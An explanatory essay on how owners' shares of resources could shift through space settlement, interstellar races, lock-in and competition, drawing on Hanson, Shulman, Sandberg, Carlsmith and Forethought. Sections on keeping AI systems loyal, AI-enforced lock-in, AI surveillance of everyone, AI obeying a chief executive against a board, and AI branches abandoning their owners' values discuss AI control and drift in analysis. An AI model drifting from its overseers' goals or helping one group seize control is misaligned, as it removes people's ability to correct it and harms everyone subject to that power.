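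Owning the ore would not settle who may use the sunlight. A company could legally own every collector it built, but a swarm of collectors that left no light for anyone else might count as appropriation by use. No court has ruled on this. *3 stages of competition* argues that building a swarm is currently legal, since spacecraft already collect solar energy without objection.

Countries are discussing extracted resources in a working group of the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The group's vice-chair prepared the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) ahead of a meeting that May. Countries at the meeting still disagreed about what counts as a space resource, how to share the benefits, what role private companies should have and who should license them, according to Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee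 2025 Updates* (2025). According to the UN space office's *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles*, the group had a general common understanding of the concepts in the headings but had not yet discussed some of the proposed text in detail.

The group's chair reported that it held eight more meetings during the committee's legal session in April 2026, according to transcripts of the United Nations' *Outer Space* session. One delegation, which described plans for a lasting presence on the Moon, said that existing law was effective and that no more binding agreements were needed. Iran's UN mission in Vienna also wanted extraction to stay within established international law, in *Iran Statement at the 65 Legal Subcommittee of COPUOS* (2026). Countries can agree on that while disagreeing about what the law permits. The draft principles will only be recommendations, even if countries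 adopt them.

Forethought's essay on improving the future suggests rules that take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's economy. If the space economy then doubled every eight months while Earth's stayed the same size, it would overtake Earth's in about four and a half years. The UN working group has a five-year plan just for drafting its recommendations.

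## Interstellar settlement

Once owners use all of the Sun's light, they can keep growing only by settling other stars, and the speed of light then ends exponential growth. Settlements that spread in all directions fill a sphere. For the sphere's volume to rise by the same percentage every year, its edge has to move faster and faster. If volume grows at a yearly rate g, the edge reaches the speed of light at a radius of

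3/g light-years.

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calls this the light cage limit. At projected population growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23% a year, human settlements would reach it about 230 to 330 light-years from Earth, between 2900 and 3400. An industry that doubled every eight months would reach it at about 3 light-years, short of the nearest star.

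After that, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If the edge of the settled region moves at a constant speed, the next doubling of volume takes 26 years after a century of expansion, and 260,000 years after a million years. Expanding from a radius of 10 light-years to 10 billion still takes 90 doublings of volume, but differences in growth rate no longer compound over them. If two owners expand in separate directions and one's edge moves 5% faster, that owner always holds about 1.16 times as much volume as the other, whereas the share formula would have given a ratio of 23.

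At this stage, each step of settlement is a round of selection. Settlers land, build an industry and launch new probes, and those who launch sooner or fly faster can pull ahead. The number of rounds is therefore the number of successive settlements between home and the frontier.

### The number of successive settlements

The number of successive settlements depends almost entirely on how far each probe flies. Crossing ten billion light-years in steps of ten light-years takes a billion settlements. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes two, because probes fly from the solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, and each one then builds probes for all the stars in the galaxy it reaches.

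*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) explains why probes might stop on the way. As the universe expands, a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched once at half the speed of light can travel at most about 4 billion light-years. Stopping every billion years to get back up to speed would extend this to 7.5 billion. Sandberg suggests that stops might be some 330 million light-years apart, about the width of the great voids between galaxies.

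| How probes travel | Length of each flight | Successive settlements | Advantage needed per settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From star to nearby star | 10 light-years | 1 billion | 2 parts in a billion |
| In longer steps between stars | 1,000 light-years | 10 million | 2 parts in 10 million |
| From galaxy to nearby galaxy | 3 million light-years | 3,300 | 0.07% |
| Across the great voids | 330 million light-years | 30 | 8% |
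| Directly to each galaxy, then to each star | Up to 10 billion light-years | 2 | 200% |

*Crossing ten billion light-years. The last column shows how many more surviving successors one type of settler would need, compared with the others, to go from 10% to 50% of the frontier without luck. The second and third step lengths are illustrations.*

Over a billion successive settlements, selection could favour differences too small for anyone to notice. If there were only two, a type of settler would need three times as many successors as the others each time, so each type's starting share would matter far more.

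Sorting can still happen in a single round if many civilisations expand independently and at very different speeds. Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) finds that high-speed strategies tend to dominate the universe even if they rarely appear. Suppose one civilisation in ten expands at 90% of the speed of light and the rest at 30%. Each fast civilisation settles 27 times as much volume as a slow one in the same period, so the fast ones hold three quarters of the settled volume before any civilisations meet.

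### Hanson's frontier

Robin Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) has very many rounds of selection. "Seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because property rights would be hard to enforce against settlers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson assumes that settlers want different things and act independently, that technology has stopped improving, and that expansion has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier. His seeds fly much further than the distance between neighbouring oases, so steps of ten light-years would overstate the number of rounds.

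The frontier's speed is the distance of a flight divided by the time from one landing to the next, including time spent building. Each oasis launches N seeds, and one in A survives the flight. Hanson shows that N equals A at a stable frontier, so each oasis has one successor on average. If N were larger than A, the number of settlers at the frontier would grow, and some of them could give up part of this growth to move faster. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier.

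For example, suppose settlers build for 50 years, then launch 1,000 seeds that fly 100 light-years at half the speed of light. Their frontier moves at 40% of light speed. If one seed in 100 survives, each settlement founds ten more. If resources double every five years, a group that left 17 years earlier could launch only 100 seeds, but it would still replace itself and its frontier would move at 43% of light speed.

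Settlers could also use the surplus to make seeds faster or tougher. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million, so a million such seeds would yield as many survivors on average as a trillion ordinary ones. Settlers who use any of their resources for other aims fall behind those who put everything into reaching the next oasis.

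*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) argues that repeated episodes of expansion have often favoured behaviour that encourages settlement, whatever the individual motives. It also accepts that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of reaching the point where internal selection keeps it expanding fast.

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire. Settlers use up whatever supports rapid growth and leave what takes too long to exploit, which may include most starlight and the mass of the stars. Few settlers stay behind, and those who do hurry to catch up. Settlers also miss some oases. Hanson suggests this could explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and no sign of alien industry, even if settlers once passed through our region.

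In the model, slower settlers could therefore still claim most of the energy, since the frontier might pass without using it. Hanson says that a second wave of settlers with different preferences could use what the first wave ignored, and that leaving out such waves is perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume that the first wave does. Selection at the frontier might then have little effect on who ends up with most of the resources.

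Enforceable claims to unsettled stars could also prevent the wildfire, but only if they were in place early. In a March 1998 email exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson wrote that property rights could only slow the frontier down. Anyone who broke the rules and got ahead would be hard to catch, because the resources needed to catch them grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

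### Shulman's reply

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that settlers with other aims could expand almost as fast as settlers who care only about expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating happy lives.

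Storing this goal on a probe would barely slow it down. A self-copying probe already needs an AI system, star maps and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Instructions for what to do after settlement might add a billionth to that, or they could just be to obey later messages from home. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman estimated that the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind the Locusts by 0.01 light-years, or about four days.

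Collisions, other accidents and differences in the distance between stars would matter far more than a four-day handicap. If chance typically put one side a year ahead of the other, the handicap would lower the Eudaimonians' chance of arriving first from 50% to 49.6%.

The universe is expanding, so no probe can ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, which Sandberg puts at about 15 billion light-years. Without that limit, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster settlers would surround the slower ones. The table shows how much a handicap matters within the limit if two owners start ten light-years apart at the same time, fly straight to their targets and keep whatever they reach first. If luck plays no part, the slower owner gets a ball of space with a radius of about 5 light-years divided by the handicap.

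| Speed handicap | Radius of the slower owner's territory | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years | 49.9% |
| 1 part in 10 billion | 50 billion light-years | 44% |
| 1 part in a billion | 5 billion light-years | 3.4% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 500 million light-years | 0.003% |

*Territory of the slower of two owners. In the first two rows, most of the ball lies beyond the reachable universe.*

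Shulman's conclusion therefore holds for a handicap of one part in a trillion, but the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything if the handicap were a thousand times larger. Owners who all started from the solar system would be much closer together than ten light-years, so a slower owner would need luck to offset its handicap.

The goal also has to survive being copied. Living things mutate, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors. Suppose a probe carries seven copies of a one-megabyte goal file, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong after each settlement. If the probe always resets each bit to the majority value, the chance of a lasting error after a billion settlements is less than one in a million. This protects the goal from accidents that affect each copy separately, but not from settlers who choose to rewrite it. In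 an earlier email discussion, Hanson said it was unclear how much such settlers would mutate.

The last step of Shulman's argument is that the Eudaimonians would at first burn resources for speed too, if that gained them more in the end. But speed is worth less as the universe fills up, and nobody has a reason to burn the last galaxies, because there is nowhere further to go. About half of the reachable volume lies in the outermost fifth of the distance. If the Eudaimonians burned everything along the first four fifths and then stopped burning, they would still have about half of their territory left to use.

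In the comments on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that owners who control a large part of the initial frontier can control a large part of the resources left at the end. But he said they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect it, which would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. If Shulman is right, each owner's share of the final resources would depend largely on its share of the initial frontier.

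### Racing from the solar system

With direct launches, the resources an owner holds at the start matter even more. Sandberg considers an owner who turns a fraction f of its mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. Their speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is

√(1 − f²).

A richer owner can send identical probes to the same places and spend the extra resources on speed. If one owner uses half of its mass for probes that travel at 86.6% of the speed of light, a rival with 1% more mass could send the same probes at 86.9%. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the rival's probes would reach a target a billion light-years away nearly four million years earlier. An owner with just over half of the resources could therefore take every target.

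The poorer owner could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there, but a richer owner who knew about this could do the same. Dust and gas would limit how fast either owner's probes could travel. Sandberg calculates that at about 99.7% of light speed, collisions with interstellar gas would heat a one-metre cubic probe to the melting point of iron. If both owners reached such a limit, extra probes would work like lottery tickets, and each owner's chance of winning would depend on how many it could send. Shares of the universe might then roughly match starting shares.

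A group with fewer resources can also reach a target first if it plans better. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. The other group's probes would take 361 years, but they can arrive after 214 years if the group first gathers resources from nearby stars. This works if it gathers for 7 to 40 years and the group with more resources doesn't do the same.

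Waiting can also be an advantage. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg concludes that competing groups might wait until their technology stops improving, although a poorer group would have reason to launch early and in secret. Hanson similarly found that settlers whose seeds face a constant risk per light-year shouldn't leave in earnest until growth at home slows. Owners would then finish most of their growth around the Sun and start the race with the shares they had reached there.

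Sandberg also doubts that a race for speed would waste much of the universe. Once probes are near the speed of light, more energy makes them only slightly faster, and gathering that energy uses only a tiny part of the space they can reach. But pursuing more and more small chances of winning could use up any amount of resources, and early conflicts might be very wasteful. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources early instead of in the far future could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

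### Strategies that some owners won't copy

Shulman's reply relies on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, after an argument in game theory. The assumption is that an owner can copy the fastest-growing strategy whatever its aims are, so those aims don't put it at a disadvantage. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed how the assumption could fail.

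He distinguished such failures from races that everyone would prefer to avoid. If one owner wants happy people and another wants paperclips, both lose when they burn galaxies to get ahead of each other. They could agree to slow down if each trusted the other to comply. Carlsmith's "locusts" have no reason to agree, because they value growth and consumption for their own sake. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

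A 1% speed handicap would leave everyone else with very little space. In the earlier example of two owners ten light-years apart, the slower one would get a ball with a radius of only about 500 light-years. To keep up, it would have to burn galaxies too, and could save only the last ones it reached. The locusts have this advantage only if they spread through many successive settlements. If probes fly directly from home to every galaxy, burning a galaxy on arrival doesn't help the locusts reach any other galaxy sooner.

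Carlsmith's other examples apply even without locusts. An owner may refuse to lie or steal, want to prevent suffering that the most competitive strategy would cause, or have to protect fragile humans. It may also spend resources keeping its values from changing, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. These handicaps could easily exceed one part in a billion, though several would affect growth or war at home more than the flight of a probe.

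One reader of the talk also warned that a race to launch probes would put owners who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. An owner who spent ten years deciding what it wanted would arrive everywhere ten years late. Over ten billion light-years, that is equivalent to travelling one part in a billion slower. Probes that obey later messages, as Shulman suggested, would avoid most of this delay, because the owner could launch them first and decide while they were on their way.

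Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least with locusts. But he finds the control this would take frightening, because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He also isn't sure that a universe of locusts would be worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps that kind of intelligence brings consciousness.

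### How much locusts could take

One reader estimated that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The reader thought defenders were roughly 80% likely to have the advantage in space. Attackers have to cross enormous distances, so whoever settles a place first could hold it using a small fraction of its resources. Sandberg also assumes that settlers can keep what they claim. Settlers could threaten to destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so an attacker would lose whatever resources it used to invade. He notes that this would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources.

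The same reader acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge quickly enough. An 80,000 Hours episode on war between galaxies describes one possible threat, a laser that could hit a planet-sized target in a neighbouring galaxy. Physics seems to allow this because there is almost nothing in between to scatter the beam. In the best case for the attacker, it would coordinate huge numbers of stellar energy collectors.

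The 20% estimate leaves out the advantage locusts could gain by arriving first. If burning resources made them even slightly faster over many settlements, they could take most of the universe without attacking anyone, and strong defences would then protect their territory too. The estimate is therefore more plausible if probes fly directly to their targets, or if owners with other aims can match the locusts' speed.

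Vacuum decay would be worse than losing territory. It is a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state, and the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. One participant in the discussion, relying on the views of better-informed people, put the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it at around 40%. If triggering it is possible, an owner with a tiny share of the universe could destroy much of what the others had settled.

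## Permanent entrenchment and competition after growth ends

Lock-in could fix owners' shares long before the owners run out of land, sunlight or galaxies. If one owner became strong enough to stop all the others from expanding, or if the main owners agreed on a division and could enforce it, growth might continue for dozens of doublings without further competition over shares.

No state has entrenched itself permanently. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell after about a century. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would remove most of the causes of such collapses. It claims that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI, the institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of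 years, and perhaps trillions. It says little about how likely anyone is to do this.

### Storing a goal

Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. An institution could instead store a mind, either a software copy of a human brain or an AI system that has discussed many difficult cases with the founders. For each new dilemma, the institution would start a fresh copy of this mind, explain the facts and ask for a judgment.

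Error correction can protect the stored mind, as it would protect the goal file on a space probe. It can also protect the mind's computations if the institution runs each step on several machines and passes on the most common answer. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of machines, so the hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 10^20 steps to 10^26 would take at most about 30% more hardware per step. Copies on several continents would guard against fires and earthquakes.

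### Keeping AI systems loyal

An AI system's goals could change as it learns, even if its hardware runs without errors. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift, and AI systems may be similar.

The institution could limit this by frequently resetting its systems to a tested state. If a task required long experience, copies with less experience could check the work. For important decisions, the institution could brief many fresh copies in different ways and take a majority vote. If each of 21 copies independently had a 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong about once in 700,000 decisions. But an argument that misleads one copy may mislead them all, in which case voting would not help.

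Forethought suggests that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, if necessary by halting philosophy or even all technological progress. Halting technological progress would probably end growth too, and an institution that halted it too early could not leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Such an institution might find it easier than today's developers do to make AI systems loyal in the first place. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban any better systems that might compete with its own. This advantage depends on the institution already being dominant.

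### Holding on to power

Forethought assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then, in principle, assign one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware that may match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times today's world output. After world output doubled eight times, it would cost 2% to 3% of output, even if computing never became cheaper.

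Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a comparable army or leaving for unsettled parts of space. Forethought is least sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world with centralised power.

Natural disasters look less threatening. Forethought cites an estimate that they have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, which would add up to a 63% risk over a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills the plants that people and animals depend on. AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. An alien civilisation could be strong enough to overthrow the institution, but we probably won't meet one for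 billions of years. Usable energy will also run out eventually.

Forethought considers its arguments about storage and dominance solid, but is less certain about loyalty. It gives at least a 20% chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. It is much more confident that one could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because a society could do that by stagnating. These arguments do not cover how anyone would become dominant in the first place.

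### From an economic lead to control

Binder points out that military power still depends on industrial capacity. The fourfold lead in production from a two-year head start could therefore also become a military lead. An automated state would need no workers to make its weapons and few soldiers to use them, so a small country with enough robots could outgun a populous one.

In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether producing twice as much as a rival could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Thirty years is roughly how long countries have recently taken to double their output. But doubling output would not give the leader this technological lead if robots just built more of the same machines, as in Binder's calculation. The leader would have twice as many weapons but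 no more advanced ones, which would probably not be enough to disarm a rival with nuclear missiles.

A lead could also grow by itself. Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the world considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. In its model, output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger bloc's share is 86%. After eight doublings of the larger bloc, about as many as solar power on land allows, its share is 99%. The two blocs have identical traits, so selection plays no part in this.

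In this model, the leader needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Otherwise, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States now produces about a quarter of world output alone and more than half with its allies. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

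Copying is the main obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories produce robots, and those factories would learn how to build the new machines. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales. Forethought thinks that would take a large, well-coordinated effort, though a small group that had seized power might be willing to make that effort. A reader of Forethought's article also argued that secrets would leak less once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know them and no human spies could get in.

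A company could coordinate more easily than a country but would start with far less capital. Forethought puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion would pass that after nine doublings. If its capital doubled every month, this would take nine months, and an AI monopoly might last that long. If it doubled every year, this would take almost nine years, which would probably give rivals time to catch up.

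### How early lock-in could come

*Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly produces better AI, will begin within ten years. If it led to fast industrial growth and someone secured control three doublings later, selection would have had little time to work. An owner with a 10% starting share and a growth gap of 30% would have reached only 17%, compared with 47% after ten doublings.

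Lock-in might have no clear date. Forethought points out that a ruler could first invest enough to stay in power for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. Even rulers who don't want to shape the distant future might do this, because faster technological change could bring many wars and power shifts within one lifetime.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value, so such a fall would mean that a good part of the outcome had been settled by 2100. The estimate is a personal judgment and covers many changes besides the distribution of resources.

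### One winner or an agreed division

Rivals might see lock-in coming and attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. Suppose two powers start with equal production, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined production. If one began doubling its production every year and the other started two years later, the latecomer's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 20% in those two years, so it would do better to attack at the start.

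Such an attack might not need a large army. Forethought notes that a cyberattack could disable a country's automated weapons and give the attacker control of them. The largest replacement event in history might then depend on a single software flaw, and the winner's success would be weak evidence about its lasting traits.

Both sides could gain from making a deal rather than fighting. Suppose the leader would win a war with 80% probability, but the war would destroy a quarter of all resources. On average, fighting would leave the leader with 60% of the original total and its rival with 15%. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave the leader between 60% and 85%. But the leader might demand more once it had grown stronger, so the rival has little reason to trust it.

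AI could make such promises credible. Forethought suggests that owners with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent their compromise, and give those systems the military power to enforce it. No owner could then break the deal when its relative strength changed.

If lock-in happens because one owner takes everything, the starting shares of all the others no longer matter. If it happens through an agreed division, most owners would probably keep something close to their share on the day of the agreement, adjusted for how much damage each could do by refusing, so a small nuclear power might get more than its economy alone would earn it. The earlier the agreement, the less time selection has had to change the starting shares.

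Owners might also prefer a general agreement because they fear being excluded later. In an example from Forethought's article, 51 out of 100 equal owners form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Seven such rounds would leave two owners. Owners who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

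### Successions and other replacements

Few owners would need an heir during a growth window of one or two decades, and it is unclear how much succession matters. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Forethought also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging.

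Automation could also remove some of those reasons. Many coups succeed because soldiers or officials start them or refuse to stop them, and obedient AI systems would do neither. An institution run by such systems would not need a successor, and its original aims could outlast its founders. But anyone who gained access to the systems' instructions could take over without persuading any soldiers.

Once growth ended, even rare replacements would add up. The table assumes many positions of equal size. One type of owner holds 10% of them at first and is 5% more likely than the others to win any vacant position.

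| Chance of losing a position in a given year | Average time between replacements | Time for the favoured type to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 4,500 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 450,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 450 million years |

*Selection by replacement after growth has ended, without luck.*

The favoured type needs about 45 replacements per position in every row. Even in the last row, there could be time for this more than 15 times over before the Sun swallows the Earth in 7 to 8 billion years. Stopping selection over such long periods would therefore require owners to be almost impossible to remove, not just rarely replaced. If there were only five owners, though, luck would probably leave one of them with everything long before 45 rounds had passed.

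### Saving and trade without growth

Shares could also change without anyone losing their position. When total resources are fixed, patient owners can buy future income from impatient ones. Blume and Easley's result about patience applies directly here because it assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds. Suppose an owner with 10% of everything discounts the future at 1% a year while the others discount it at 2%. If all owners have accurate beliefs, can trade freely and care about proportional changes in consumption, this owner will hold half of everything after about 220 years.

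New technology could also change owners' shares, but only until the owners had made all the important discoveries. Forethought suggests that the world's values might then stabilise without much effort, provided people no longer aged and anyone could easily give AI systems any goal. Forethought also relies on the strategy-stealing assumption, that AI systems are equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals are.

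### Why competition might continue

As Carlsmith mentioned, that assumption could fail if some owners don't care what their successors want. Those owners can try out new designs at once and send copies to distant places without testing whether the copies stay loyal. Some countries had a large influence on the world through colonies that became very powerful after breaking away.

Carelessness also has a drawback, because an owner has not preserved its position if its successors want something else. Suppose a careless owner founds 5% more branches in each round than a careful one, but 2% of its branches abandon its values each round. Its loyal branches still increase by 2.9% per round relative to the careful owner's. If 10% abandon its values, they decrease by 5.5% per round on the same measure. Selection would therefore favour some care but not necessarily the maximum, and the disloyal branches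 would bring new values into the competition.

This advantage would be small if owners could easily check whether their AI obeyed them, and larger if each new generation of AI worked so differently from the last that old tests were of little use. Competition could continue under a single ruler, with parts of the administration competing for resources. A ruler who suppressed this competition might not notice when an important part of the administration stopped working well.

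Endless competition could leave more than one kind of owner. Many species of plankton coexist in the same water even though they compete intensely for the same sunlight. One reason is that when a species becomes common, selection favours others that specialise against it, so its advantage shrinks. If a strategy grew 5% faster than its rivals while rare, but lost this advantage once it held 30% of all resources, its share would rise to about 30% and stay there however many rounds followed.

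Rivals can also form alliances, so an owner who is stronger than any single competitor may still be weaker than all of them together. Alliances work best when owners have similar amounts of power, deal with each other repeatedly and remember who broke a promise. They work less well when one owner has a very large lead, or when allies are thousands of light-years apart. AI systems might also be able to merge and pursue a combined goal, which would reduce the number of competitors without any of them losing a war.

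### When defence is easier than attack

Strong defences would prevent most replacements through war. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that widespread space settlement could make defence permanently easier than attack. Each owner could then keep the star systems it first acquired indefinitely. Owners might still sell or give some away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

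Defences of this kind might also limit what patient owners could gain by saving. An owner who had borrowed against the future output of its star could refuse to repay, and the lender would have no way to seize the star, so lenders would offer little credit. Owners could still trade on the spot, but an impatient owner could not easily trade its distant future output for goods now.

Even perfect defences would not stop an owner's AI systems from changing their goals, or a staff member from taking control of those systems. They would also prevent a single ruler from subduing settlers who had established themselves around another star, so Forethought's dominant institution has to stop unauthorised departures. An agreed division needs less control because each owner only has to defend what it already holds.

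The advantage of defence might also come too late to preserve today's shares. Owners in the solar system are close together, and whoever controls the sunlight or the launch sites could weaken the others before any of them had a star of its own.

### Whether present claims would survive

Some investors expect that shares in today's AI companies will one day be worth whole galaxies, which assumes that someone will still enforce shareholders' claims. A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but it would have little power to use that right if the company's AI systems obeyed the chief executive and were stronger than the police. Earlier changes in technology have also brought new elites to power, as when industrialists gained influence at the expense of landowners.

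There are reasons to expect more continuity this time. AI companies publish rules for how their systems should behave, including respect for the law, and changing those rules in secret would take the help of many employees, some of whom would probably resign or alert the government. Most of the people with the power to redesign the economy already own a lot of property, so they have reason to keep property rights. A fast transition would also leave little time to set up a different system. But these reasons apply less to a company whose leaders and staff act together, or to a government that takes part in the scheme.

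Automation could also weaken the protection that ordinary shareholders get from the state. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence. A government with automated factories and weapons would need neither their taxes nor their service. It could confiscate their shares without losing much production or military strength.

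Legal ownership may therefore be a poor measure of starting share. Control over AI systems, energy and weapons would matter more if courts could no longer enforce their decisions. An investor who owned a tenth of the world's stocks but had no such control could lose everything before the first doubling. If the people with control then agreed on how to divide things among themselves and had AI systems enforce the agreement, the investor would have no later chance to recover the loss.
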